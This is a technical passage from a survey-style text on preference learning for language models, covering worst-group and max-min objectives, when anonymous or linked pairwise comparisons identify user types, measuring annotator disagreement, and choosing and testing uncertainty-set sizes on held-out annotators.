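Any method that takes a minimum over different people's raw rewards needs those rewards to share a level and a scale. Such methods include max-min training over a finite list of groups and, for mixtures, the rules that protect every type or the worst-off fraction. A divergence ball over population shares has the same requirement, because its adversary shifts weight towards the types with the lowest values. When users are weightings of a fixed list of rewards, the constants belong to the listed rewards instead of to people. For example, if a separately trained brevity model returns scores that are 1 higher, the max-min policy over the full simplex moves from medium to the same even mix of detailed and medium. A narrow range of weights reduces this effect, because the extra constant is then almost the same for every user in the set.

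If the policy knows each user's type and can respond freely to each, the constants cause no problem, because giving every type its own best policy solves the max-min problem whatever the levels and scales.

Methods that take the worst case over losses avoid the constants in another way. The DPO loss uses only the difference in reward between a chosen and a rejected response, so adding 1 to all of one group's rewards changes nothing in Group Robust Preference Optimization. The same holds for divergence balls around comparisons. However, the worst case no longer concerns welfare, because the loss would be low even if a model perfectly predicted which of two useless answers someone would choose.

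Ramesh and colleagues connect their worst-group loss to welfare by deriving it from a max-min problem over the groups' KL-penalised rewards. But the derivation relies on the group label in the prompt, so it gives no such guarantee for a single policy serving users of unknown type.

Losses also remain sensitive to how consistently people choose. Suppose a policy with group labels predicts both types' choice probabilities perfectly, and annotators compare the three pairs of responses equally often. The detail users' average loss is 0.51. If the brevity users' rewards are half as large, their average loss is 0.64, and no policy can reduce it because it comes entirely from randomness in their choices. Group Robust Preference Optimization would still keep moving weight to the brevity users. This is harmless while the policy fits both groups exactly, but a model of limited capacity would lose accuracy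 for detail users without being able to improve it for brevity users. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would correct this, but the developer would have to estimate that minimum separately for each group, with the least data for the smallest groups.

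## What comparison data can reveal about the set of users

A common level and scale would let a developer compare users, but the developer would still need to know which users exist. The evidence is usually comparisons, and many datasets are anonymous (they don't record which choices came from the same person). Even with unlimited anonymous data, several populations can fit equally well, and the best robust policy isn't the same for all of them.

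### Different populations with the same win rates

Even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, the developer in the running example would learn only the three win rates given earlier: 72.8% for detailed over brief, 59.8% for detailed over medium and 67.7% for medium over brief. A model with two user types has five unknowns (two reward differences for each type and one type's share), so three win rates can't determine them all.

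Both populations below produce exactly these win rates. Each person in them has a fixed ranking of the three responses and always chooses the higher-ranked one.

| Ranking, best to worst | Population P | Population Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed, medium, brief | 49.8% | 39.8% |
| Detailed, brief, medium | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Medium, detailed, brief | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Medium, brief, detailed | 4.9% | 14.9% |
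| Brief, medium, detailed | 22.3% | 12.3% |

The brief response is the favourite of 22.3% of people in P and 12.3% in Q. Across all populations that fit the data, this share ranges from zero to 27.2%. The medium response comes last for 10% of people in P and 20% in Q, so the developer also can't determine from the data how many people would find this compromise the worst option.

Two linked comparisons per person would distinguish P from Q. If everyone compares detailed with medium and then medium with brief, the people who choose detailed and then medium are those in the first row of the table. They make up 49.8% of P and 39.8% of Q.

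Real people choose less consistently than this, but modeling their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't remove the problem. Suppose about 58% of users have rewards of roughly 2.1, 1.4 and 0 for the detailed, medium and brief responses, while the other 42% have no preference and choose at random. With more exact values, this population produces the same three win rates as the original one, but nobody in it prefers the brief response. Giving everyone the detailed response causes no regret here, while the medium response lowers the reward of each user who prefers detail by 0.7 and helps no one. In the original population, the detailed response gives a fifth of users no reward.

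Indifferent users can take the place of a disagreement because opposing votes cancel in pooled data. If the brevity users' rewards were the exact negative of the detail users', and $z$ were the detail users' reward difference for some pair, the pooled win rate would be

$$0.8\,\sigma(z)+0.2\,\sigma(-z)\;=\;0.6\,\sigma(z)+0.4\cdot\tfrac12.$$

The right side describes a population with 60% detail users and 40% indifferent ones. The two populations match on every pair, however many prompts and responses the developer tests. Chidambaram and colleagues use the case of equal shares, where every pair splits evenly, to prove that binary choices can't identify a population. The brevity users in the example are nearly opposites of the detail users, and would be exact opposites if the medium response were worth 1 to both types instead of 1.2.

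### When anonymous comparisons are enough

According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), pairwise data determine the conditional preference distribution, which gives the probability that each response in a pair wins for a given prompt. A single Bradley–Terry reward could explain these probabilities, but so could a mixture of user types.

In some cases only one mixture fits the data. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with at least five responses, anonymous win rates determine both the types and the shares in a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types. The exceptions have measure zero, so rewards and shares drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being one.

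Fewer than five responses would give too few equations to solve for two types. A set of $n$ responses has $n(n-1)/2$ win rates, each giving one equation, and two types have $2n-1$ unknowns. Four responses therefore give six equations in seven unknowns, while five give ten equations in nine. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the equations as polynomials and used algebraic geometry. They showed that if the solution is unique at one well-behaved choice of parameters, it is unique almost everywhere. They then checked one such choice with algebra software.

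The theorem assumes that there are exactly two types, that both follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the developer knows the exact win rate for all ten pairs among the same five responses. Preference datasets often contain only one pair per prompt, so a developer would have to use a reward model to carry information between prompts, which the theorem doesn't cover. With five responses there is one more equation than there are unknowns, so the data could in principle rule out the two-type model. But if the model fits, a population with more types might also fit.

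Anonymous comparisons can reveal user types only because the logistic function is curved. If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with the difference in reward, a pooled win rate would depend only on the average difference, and no number of responses would reveal the types. The logistic function is nearly straight over the range that matters. At a reward difference of 1, it gives a win rate of 73.1%, while a straight line with the same slope at zero gives 75%. The developer therefore has to measure win rates very precisely, and small departures from the assumed formula in people's choices could look like evidence about user types.

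Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two responses and two user types, no method can learn from anonymous comparisons how responses rank by average reward. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, because anyone who knew both types' rewards and shares could calculate the average. The results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues allow exceptions, and one exception is enough for an impossibility proof.

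Such an exception is easy to construct. Suppose 11.6% of users give one special response a reward of 2 and all others 0, while the remaining 88.4% give the special response 0 and all others 0.2. Each response then wins half the time against any other. The special response has the highest average reward, 0.23 compared with 0.18, but it can't be identified from the data. The example works for any number of responses. Slightly different rewards could make the population identifiable, but every win rate would still be close to 50%, so finding the special response could take an enormous number of comparisons.

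More responses don't help if preferences vary continuously. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users' rewards for $n$ responses follow a joint normal distribution and that each person chooses the response with the higher reward. The covariances show which responses the same people tend to like. For any $n\ge3$, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances produce the same win rates. After fixing the level and scale, there are $n-2$ more unknowns than win rates, so each additional response widens the gap, whereas additional responses closed the gap for two Bradley–Terry types. Whether anonymous data suffice therefore depends on which kinds of population the developer rules out beforehand.

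If a user is a set of non-negative weights, summing to one, on a fixed list of rewards, and those rewards vary independently across pairs, no two users can be exact opposites. Because $\sigma(z)-\frac12$ is an odd function, anonymous win rates over enough varied pairs determine the population averages of products of odd numbers of weights, such as $w_iw_jw_k$. The weights sum to one, so adding these averages over every $k$ gives the average of $w_iw_j$. The same step gives the averages of all other products of even numbers of weights, and together the averages determine how common each weighting is. The argument assumes that everyone chooses equally consistently, and it relies on the same slight curvature of $\sigma$.

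### Rankings and choices among three

Opposing votes don't cancel in the same way when people choose their favourite of three responses. Two people with opposite preferences tend to pick the two extremes, while indifferent people pick the middle response a third of the time. If users in the example choose each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, 28.4% of the original population choose medium, compared with 31.8% of the population with indifferent users.

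Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics, published by Fox and others in 2012, which shows how much such choices can reveal. They suppose that each user's reward is $\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of features and $\theta$ is the user's own list of coefficients. One choice among at least three responses from each of infinitely many users determines the whole distribution of $\theta$, under three further conditions:

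- The distribution's moments don't grow too quickly, which holds for normal and uniform distributions, among others.
- The features of the responses vary in every direction around zero.
- The prompts and responses that a user sees are independent of that user's preferences.

The last condition may fail if annotators write their own prompts, because people who want brief answers may ask different questions.

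Complete rankings contain more information but can still leave the mixture of types ambiguous. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, studied a model in which a person builds a ranking by choosing a favourite, removing it, and choosing again from the rest. They proved that a mixture of $k$ types isn't identifiable in general with $2k-1$ or fewer alternatives. So with three responses and two types, as in the running example, even complete rankings can't rule out every ambiguity. Four alternatives are enough for two types. With $m\ge6$ alternatives, up to $\lfloor(m-2)/2\rfloor!$ types are identifiable outside exceptional cases, which is two types for six alternatives and 24 for ten.

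This is consistent with the result on choices among three alternatives because Zhao and colleagues consider one fixed list of alternatives with no known features, while the theorem from econometrics relies on choices from many sets of responses whose features vary.

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research that fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election. Four types aren't identifiable in general with five alternatives, and the theorem that establishes identifiability outside exceptional cases requires at least six. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well. Similarly, a developer who guaranteed each fitted type a minimum could be protecting types that another equally good fit doesn't contain.

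For the continuous normal model, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine the means and covariances, apart from the level and scale. They also give an efficient algorithm that needs a number of observations proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, and show that this dependence is close to the best possible. But their bound on the number of observations also contains the factor $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses. Even when all six rankings are equally common, this factor is about $5\times10^{18}$. The bound therefore shows that the problem is solvable in principle, but it gives no useful estimate of how many annotators a developer would need.

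### Linking one person's answers

Linked comparisons reveal types more directly. Suppose everyone in the example answers once about each of the three pairs, and their answers are independent once we know their type. Let $c_{ij}$ be the covariance across people between answers to pairs $i$ and $j$, and let $c_{123}$ be the average product of all three answers' deviations from their means. If there are two types, with shares $p$ and $1-p$, then

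$$\frac{c_{123}^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}}=\frac{(1-2p)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

In the example, the left side equals 2.25, which gives shares of 80% and 20%. For the population with indifferent users, it is about 0.12. The formula requires no assumption about how rewards produce choices, such as a logistic curve, but it does require exactly two types of user who differ on all three pairs.

Asking each person about the same pair twice also helps, as it did for telling blended users from a mixed population. When comparing the detailed response with the brief one, 79% of the original population would repeat their answer, compared with 68% of the population with indifferent users. About 60 people are enough to make this difference twice its standard error. If each person instead made a single choice among three responses, you would need about 700 people.

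The two answers can also come from different questions. Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of standard estimators can't recover the variance of users' reward differences from anonymous comparisons. They then show how to approximate it by training a model to predict two answers from the same annotator jointly. The estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{reward difference})\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{choice probability})}{\sigma'(\bar z)^2},$$

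where $\bar z$ is the average reward difference and both variances are across users. For detailed and brief, this gives 2.9, close to the true value of 2.56.

Shirali and colleagues use the variance to correct DPO's formula for the pooled win rate. The correction is an approximation for small differences, and it can overshoot. In the running example, detailed beats brief 73% of the time. At the true average reward difference, DPO's usual formula predicts 77% and the corrected formula predicts 65%. In their simulation with three user types, however, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

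With enough answers from one person, a developer can estimate that person's rewards without modeling the population. For a reward that is linear in $d$ features, the method of Chidambaram and colleagues needs the person's choice probability on each of $d$ sufficiently different pairs, and a single answer per pair isn't enough to determine that probability. They add that realistic reward models have so many features that this approach would require a very large number of answers.

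Sharing information between users reduces the number of comparisons needed. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, arrange the scores in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. They assume that a few underlying features of the items explain most of the table, though users may respond to those features differently. Comparing a small fraction of the pairs is then enough to estimate every score up to a constant for each user, which they set by making each user's scores average zero. The method needs many people to judge the same items, which is easier to arrange for short videos, one of their test cases, than for answers to prompts that users write themselves.

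Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, make no assumption about how users resemble each other. They ask how many times each person must repeat a comparison before a developer can rank alternatives by average utility. If $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between two alternatives, a number of repetitions proportional to $\log(1/\Delta)$ is necessary and sufficient. A simple method that estimates each person's utilities within their allowed range and averages them can need as many as $1/\Delta^2$, because cutting off estimates outside that range introduces a bias.

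One of their better methods gives more than proportional credit for consistent answers. If someone chooses a response $W$ times out of $d$, its estimated advantage is $H_W-H_{d-W}$, up to a fixed scale, where $H_k=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k$ and $H_0=0$. With three repetitions, choosing the same response every time counts as 1.83 and choosing it twice counts as 0.5. The expected value of this estimate equals the first $d$ terms of a series for the true difference in reward:

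$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{q^k-(1-q)^k}{k},$$

where $q$ is the person's probability of choosing the response.

In an example from the first section, long summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones but win slightly less than half of their comparisons. Three repetitions correct the ranking, but the expected lead for long summaries is only 0.004, compared with a true lead of 0.33, so noise would hide it unless a very large number of people took part. Ten repetitions raise the expected lead to 0.16. Another algorithm by Aiyer and Shao randomises how many answers it uses, which keeps the average number constant, although some people must still answer many times.

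All these calculations assume that repeated answers are independent given the person's preferences. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem more certain than they are. Repeated answers are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that one large public dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per person on average.

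Information about annotators can partly replace repetition. Shirali and colleagues suggest using questionnaires to infer a person's type. Suppose 90% of older annotators and 70% of younger ones are detail users, and each type has the same rewards at any age. The two age groups give six win rates, and there are six unknowns (four reward differences and two shares), so a unique answer is possible but not certain. If the types were exact opposites, a mix of detail users and indifferent people could still produce the same win rates in each age group as the real mix of detail and brevity users. And if age had nothing to do with preference, both groups would have the same win rates, so recording age would add no information.

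At the other extreme, a developer might already know the types and ask one user of each type about every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that the developer can then learn the average reward from the cases where all of them agree. In the example, a detail user and a brevity user both choose detailed over medium 16% of the time and both choose medium 24% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these two rates is −0.4, which is the sum of the users' reward differences, 0.8 and −1.2. The two users disagree the other 60% of the time, and the method discards those answers. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and always finds the best average policy must discard all disagreements. Fitting a separate reward model for each type avoids discarding them.

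They tested this approach on Llama-3-8B with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. With anonymous labels, the reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and the DPO policy's implicit reward agreed on 67.4%. With labels on which all three types agreed, the figures were 93.9% and 71.7%. The researchers sampled answers from the simulated users until they agreed on each pair, so the test doesn't account for the discarded answers.

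### What disagreement means

When annotators disagree, some may have lasting differences in taste, some may be choosing inconsistently, and some may have no preference but have to pick one response anyway. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask which kinds of data can separate these explanations. They code a choice of one response as 1, a choice of the other as −1, and no preference as 0, which also covers refusals and responses that a person considers impossible to compare. For each pair they define three quantities:

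- The mean preference $\mu$ is the average answer.
- Stable disagreement $\tau$ is the variance across people of each person's own average answer.
- Hidden indifference $\alpha$ is the proportion of answers that would be 0 if the form allowed it.

If people with no preference choose at random when forced, anonymous data determine $\mu$ exactly. The other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

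$$\alpha\le1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

For detailed and brief in the running example, $\mu$ is 0.46. The table shows four populations with that mean.

| Population | Stable disagreement $\tau$ | Hidden indifference $\alpha$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone chooses detailed 73% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 80% detail users, 20% brevity users | 0.37 | 0 |
| 73% always choose detailed, 27% always choose brief | 0.79 | 0 |
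| 46% always choose detailed, 54% have no preference | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Only the two middle rows include people who usually prefer brevity. Saravanan and colleagues point out that a developer might want to treat the disagreement as noise in the first population, personalise responses in the third, and ask people for more information in the last. When two populations produce the same anonymous data but require different actions, any rule based on those data will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

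Asking the same person the same question more than once makes it possible to measure stable disagreement, $\tau$. It is twice the difference between the rate at which two different people disagree and the rate at which people disagree with themselves. In the example, two random users disagree about detailed and brief 39.6% of the time, and one user asked twice gives different answers 21.0% of the time, so $\tau$ is 2 × (0.396 − 0.210), or about 0.37. Repeats don't reveal $\alpha$, because someone with no preference and someone who keeps changing their mind both answer inconsistently. An option to abstain or declare a tie reveals $\alpha$ but not $\tau$. With both kinds of data, a developer can determine all three quantities.

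The assumption that indifferent people choose at random makes anonymous data look more informative than it may be. If they tend to pick the longer response, the pooled win rate mixes this habit with real preferences, and even $\mu$ is no longer identifiable. Repeats wouldn't expose such habits either, because an annotator who always picks the shorter response to finish sooner contributes to stable disagreement just as a brevity user does. Saravanan and colleagues say that such disagreement need not reflect a meaningful difference in values.

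They tested their results only on synthetic data built to match the theory. A rule that used 512 anonymous labels per pair did little better than chance at choosing the right one of three actions. Adding up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with an abstain option per pair let them identify all three reliably. Their general guarantees require far more data. Classifying a single pair with 95% confidence, when both $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are 0.1 away from the thresholds for changing the action, takes about 15,000 repeated pairs of answers and 61,000 anonymous labels. A developer could collect that much data for a few representative prompts at most.

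### The cost of not knowing

Gölz and colleagues use distortion to calculate how much average utility can be lost when comparisons are anonymous. They show that with one comparison per user and many responses, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than the limit that Brodkey and colleagues reach for groups, even if the number of users is unlimited. The formula is the same, with $\beta$ in place of $b$ as the measure of how strongly utility differences affect choices. The proof uses a population like the one above in which users split evenly on every pair. Since the data look the same whichever response is special, no method can identify it more reliably than chance, and with many responses the probability of picking it by chance is small.

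The table shows the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee and the upper bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for Borda count. Borda count ranks responses the same way ordinary reward fitting does.

| $\beta$ | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, even when the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. Under that limit, standard RLHF can do exponentially badly as $\beta$ grows. Gölz and colleagues show this with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Most people like $c$ best, get a little value from $a$ and none from $b$, while a tiny minority likes only $b$. Nearly all the comparisons involve $c$, which almost always wins, but the minority's votes let $b$ beat it slightly more often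 than $a$ does, so the fitted reward ranks $b$ above $a$. If the reference policy almost never produces $c$, the KL limit leaves only $a$ and $b$ to choose from, and RLHF favors $b$, which has no value to nearly everyone.

Without a KL limit, which pairs are compared can still change the ranking, as it did for the Pew survey questions. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half of users give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% makes DPO rank the first response highest instead of the second, although the second still has the higher average reward. Collecting more data under the same sampling rule wouldn't correct this mistake.

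Linking comparisons from the same user helps only if the method uses the links. Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with several comparisons per user, the lower bound still holds for any method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other response in the pooled comparisons. This condition seems reasonable, and both Borda count and Nash learning satisfy it. But a response with the highest average utility can lose every pooled contest if a minority values it highly and the majority is nearly indifferent. Only a method that analyzes each person's answers together could detect this.

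These bounds apply to the average user, and guarantees for the worst-off type are weaker. When a population of opposite types and a population of indifferent users produce identical data, a method must choose the same policy for both, even if it suits only one. A developer can take the worst case over every population that fits the data, but with anonymous comparisons this set doesn't shrink to a single population as the data grow, so the robust policy may protect users who prefer brevity even when there are none.

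### What the data determine for each kind of set

The table compares what unlimited data can determine for each way of specifying users. Even in the best case, the data determine each person's rewards only up to a constant.

| Uncertainty set | Anonymous comparisons | Linked comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite list of groups | With group labels, each group's win rates but not the disagreement inside it. Without labels, the groups only in special cases | Each member's reward differences, given enough varied answers per person |
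| All weightings of a fixed list of rewards | How common each weighting is, if the rewards vary enough and everyone chooses equally consistently. The full simplex comes from the developer's list | Each person's weights, and whether the list explains that person's choices |
| Divergence ball | The centre, for the prompts and pairs collected, but not the radius | The centre of a ball over people as well, but not the radius |
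| Mixture of user types | Two Bradley–Terry types, given at least five responses and no exceptional case. Not mixtures in general | The types and their shares, given enough varied answers per person |

The radius of a divergence ball is undetermined in both columns because it describes how far future users may differ from the people who supplied the data. More comparisons from the same annotators make the estimate of the centre more precise but provide no information about the radius.

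## Choosing the size of the set and testing it on unseen users

Comparison data don't determine how large the uncertainty set should be, so the developer has to decide. Every way of constructing the set has a setting that controls the set's size.

| Uncertainty set | Size setting | How published work chooses it | If the set is too small | If the set is too large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finite list of groups | Number of groups | By hand, often from labels such as country | Disagreement inside groups goes unseen | Each group has too little data |
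| All weightings of a fixed list of rewards | Limits on the weights | The full simplex, or a fixed distance from a stated preference | Some users' real priorities fall outside the limits | The policy protects imaginary users who care about one quality |
| Divergence ball | Radius | By validation, or by trying several values | Future populations fall outside the ball | The policy stays close to the reference policy |
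| Mixture of user types | Number of types | By watching when the fit to validation data stops improving | Small types merge into large ones | Spurious types receive protection |

### Settings chosen by hand

Group labels are the easiest starting point. Ramesh and colleagues used five countries from their survey data, and a different five could have produced a different worst-off country. Splitting users into more groups also makes the smallest group smaller, which loosens the error bound Jian and Yang prove for TPO, their method with separate balls for group shares, prompts and labels. The bound scales inversely with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so dividing every group into 16 equal parts would roughly double it.

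The developer also needs enough data to find out which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\Delta^4$ is sufficient, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the worst-off group and the nearest other group, measured by how evenly each group's ideal policy spreads its probability over the responses. Halving the gap multiplies this number by 16. In the running example, the two types' ideal policies are equally spread out, so the gap is zero and the bound is infinite. Confusing the types would do no harm, however, because the max-min policy serves both equally well.

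Their method, which builds each group's reward from shared traits, also requires choosing the number of traits. They used two for film reviews and 16 for mathematics problems, with two groups of users in each task. Two traits are enough to give each of two groups its own reward, so neither setting forced the groups to share any. The gains for small minorities must have come from some other effect of the shared layer on training.

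A radius is harder to interpret than a number of groups. For WDPO, Xu and colleagues tuned a coefficient used in place of the radius. They used values between 50 and 100 on the emotion data and between 0.005 and 0.01 for the leaderboard tests, so a value that works in one experiment can't be used to choose the value for another.

KLDPO's temperature $\tau$ ranged from 1 to 0.005 in the same experiments. If one comparison's loss is 0.1 higher than another's, it gets 1.1 times the weight when $\tau=1$ and almost 500 million times the weight when $\tau=0.005$. At the lower setting, a single comparison can get nearly all the weight in a training batch. In a batch of 64, putting all the weight on one comparison corresponds to a KL radius of about 4.2, far above the 1.61 that is enough to include any group supplying a fifth of the data.

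Xu and colleagues' error bounds can also fail for large balls, because they require every distribution in the ball to contain enough different pairs to determine the rewards. In the running example, with each pair compared equally often, a ball with a KL radius of 1.10 includes a distribution in which everyone compares the detailed response with the brief one. Such data contain no information about the medium response, so the bounds fail before the radius reaches 1.61.

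### Settings chosen by validation

A developer can instead train with several sizes and keep the one that does best on validation data, but the result depends on how "best" is measured. Jian and Yang chose TPO's settings by average accuracy on validation data with the same group shares, prompts and preferences as the training data. A well-trained ordinary policy should be hard to beat on such data. In the running example, the detailed response averages 1.6 for held-out users from the same population and the medium response averages 1.2, so choosing the size by this average would always lead to a set small enough to keep the detailed response.

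Jian and Yang's search shows that a set can fail to include the population it is meant to cover. Their six groups made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data, and they tested a change in group shares by making all six equal. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.32, but the largest radius in the search was 0.2, so none of the group balls they considered contained the test population. A ball would need a radius of 0.97 to include a population made up entirely of the smallest group.

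They also varied the radii one at a time. The group radius had little effect, and performance rose with the prompt radius before levelling off. Moderate values of the label radius helped, but large ones reduced accuracy. If the adversary can flip half the labels, the policy minimizes its worst-case loss by treating both responses as equally good, so it learns nothing from training. *DPO-PRO* limits the adversary to avoid such caution, but the developer still has to choose the radius.

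A better validation rule would have the developer decide how much average performance to give up, then choose the set that most helps the worst-served validation users within that limit. In the running example, always giving the medium response reduces the average reward by 25%. With a 10% limit, the model could give the medium response 40% of the time, which would raise the brevity users' reward from 0 to 0.48.

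The developer can also start from the smallest group that deserves protection and convert its share of the data into a radius. Choosing that group is a policy decision, which validation scores can inform but not settle. People outside the company can understand and dispute a statement such as "we protect any group that makes up at least 5% of users", unlike a temperature of 0.005.

### Sampling error and population shift

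There are two different reasons to enlarge a set. A finite sample of annotators may not represent the population they came from, and future users may come from a different population. For distances such as total variation and Wasserstein, the two add up:

$$D(P_{\text{future}},\hat P_n)\ \le\ D(P_{\text{future}},P_0)+D(P_0,\hat P_n),$$

where $\hat P_n$ is the sample and $P_0$ the population that produced it. The last term shrinks as the sample grows, while the first stays the same however many annotators from $P_0$ take part.

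Suppose a developer in the running example knows the types of 100 annotators, of whom 20 prefer brevity. A 95% margin for sampling error is about 8 percentage points, so the set includes populations with up to 28% brevity users, and the detailed response is best for all of them. With 10,000 annotators, the margin is less than 1 point and the detailed response is still best. If the product then launches in a country where 45% of users prefer brevity, the detailed response averages 1.1 there and the medium one 1.2, so the extra annotators made the developer more confident in a response that is worse for these users.

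The radius in WDPO's theory, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, covers only sampling error, and so does a statistical confidence bound. Mukherjee and colleagues take the worst case over all reward parameters within a margin of the estimate. Apart from a small regularisation term, the margin is

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2N}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $N$ the number of comparisons, $\delta$ the permitted chance of error, $\gamma$ the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed range of rewards, and $C$ a constant that the theory doesn't specify. This is the only setting so far that follows from the data without tuning, but it is very cautious. Take $C=1$, rewards between −2 and 2, a 5% chance of error, and the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2 model. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin on a typical reward difference is 2.6. Reducing it to 0.1 would take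 about seven million comparisons.

Such calculations usually treat comparisons as independent, which they aren't when one person makes many of them. Suppose 100 people in the example each compare the detailed and brief responses 100 times. Treating these as 10,000 independent choices gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points for the win rate. The true standard error is 3.1 points, because the share of brevity users in a sample of only 100 people varies by chance.

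Past differences between populations can suggest a plausible margin for population shift, though no formula gives its exact size. A developer with annotators from several countries can leave out each country in turn and measure how far its preferences lie from those of the rest. If the distances are mostly around 0.1 and the largest is 0.3, a margin of 0.05 would be hard to defend. This method assumes that new populations will differ from the old ones about as much as the old ones differ from each other.

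### A test on people left out of training

Most evaluations hold out comparisons but not people. Ramesh and colleagues tested on the same five countries they trained on, so their results show how well the method serves the listed countries on new questions, but not how well it serves a country missing from the list. Because their prompts include the country's name, a test on a sixth country would also show how the policy responds to an unfamiliar name.

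A test of the uncertainty set would hold out people:

1. Assign each annotator, with all of that person's comparisons, to training, validation or testing. In a separate version, leave out an entire country or group.
2. Train one policy with each kind of set, using the same reference policy, training data and number of tuning runs. Include ordinary training as a baseline.
3. Choose every size setting on the validation annotators by a rule fixed in advance.
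4. Ask the test annotators to compare each policy's responses with those of a common baseline, and calculate a win rate for each person.
5. Report the average, the worst group and the lowest tenth of users.

Randomly chosen test annotators come from the same population as the training annotators, so testing on them measures sampling error. Testing for population shift requires leaving a whole group out of training. The lowest-scoring tenth of test users matters because it can include neglected people whom no group label identifies, such as users who prefer short answers and are spread evenly across age groups.

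Measuring the lowest tenth is difficult when each person makes few judgements, because some people will fall there by chance. Suppose the baseline in the running example gives the three responses equal probability. The true win rate among the lowest tenth is 28% if the policy always gives the detailed response and 53% if it always gives the medium one. With ten judgements per person, the observed win rates would be about 17% and 25%, so the policy that always gives the medium response would appear to neglect a tenth of its users even though it treats everyone alike.

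A simple correction is to use half of each person's judgements to find the lowest tenth and the other half to measure how well the policy serves that tenth. With five judgements in each half, the two policies' expected figures are 35% and 53%. The 35% is still too high, because chance puts some detail users in the selected tenth, but the difference between the policies is now clear.

### Data that identify the annotator

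This kind of test needs a record of who made each comparison. PRISM, the 2024 dataset that supplied the earlier example about the South African president, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. They held 8,011 conversations, about five each, with 21 language models, and rated up to four responses at the start of each conversation. Countries average only 20 participants, so a test on one held-out country will often include only a handful of people. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same responses.

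Community Alignment (2025) has almost 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 annotators in five countries. That is about 60 per person, enough to select the lowest tenth of annotators using half of each person's comparisons and measure that group using the other half. But with five countries, a developer can run only five tests that each leave out one country, which would be little basis for estimating how large a shift to expect in a sixth. PRISM has more variety between countries but less evidence about each person.

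The annotators in both datasets judged responses from other models, so an offline test can measure only how well a new policy's implicit reward predicts those judgements. To learn whether held-out people would like the new policy's responses better, a researcher would have to ask people to judge those responses or train a reward model to predict their judgements.

### Different sets on the same data

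No published experiment appears to compare all four kinds of set on the same data. Jian and Yang's comes closest, comparing a ball over group shares, WDPO's Wasserstein ball over comparisons, and the full TPO method. They use the group ball to represent Group Robust Preference Optimization, but that method allows every mixture of groups, while their ball had a radius of at most 0.2. The experiment did not include a fixed list of rewards or a learned mixture.

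The table gives percentage accuracy on the emotion data, averaged over three training runs. The combined shift equalized the group shares, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and raised the weight on anger in the simulated preferences from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Model | Training | No shift, average | No shift, worst group | Combined shift, average | Combined shift, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
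| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DPO | 86.9 | 77.8 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Group ball | 84.9 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | WDPO | 84.9 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | TPO | 87.0 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO | 88.8 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Group ball | 89.0 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | WDPO | 87.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | TPO | 90.6 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 83.2 |

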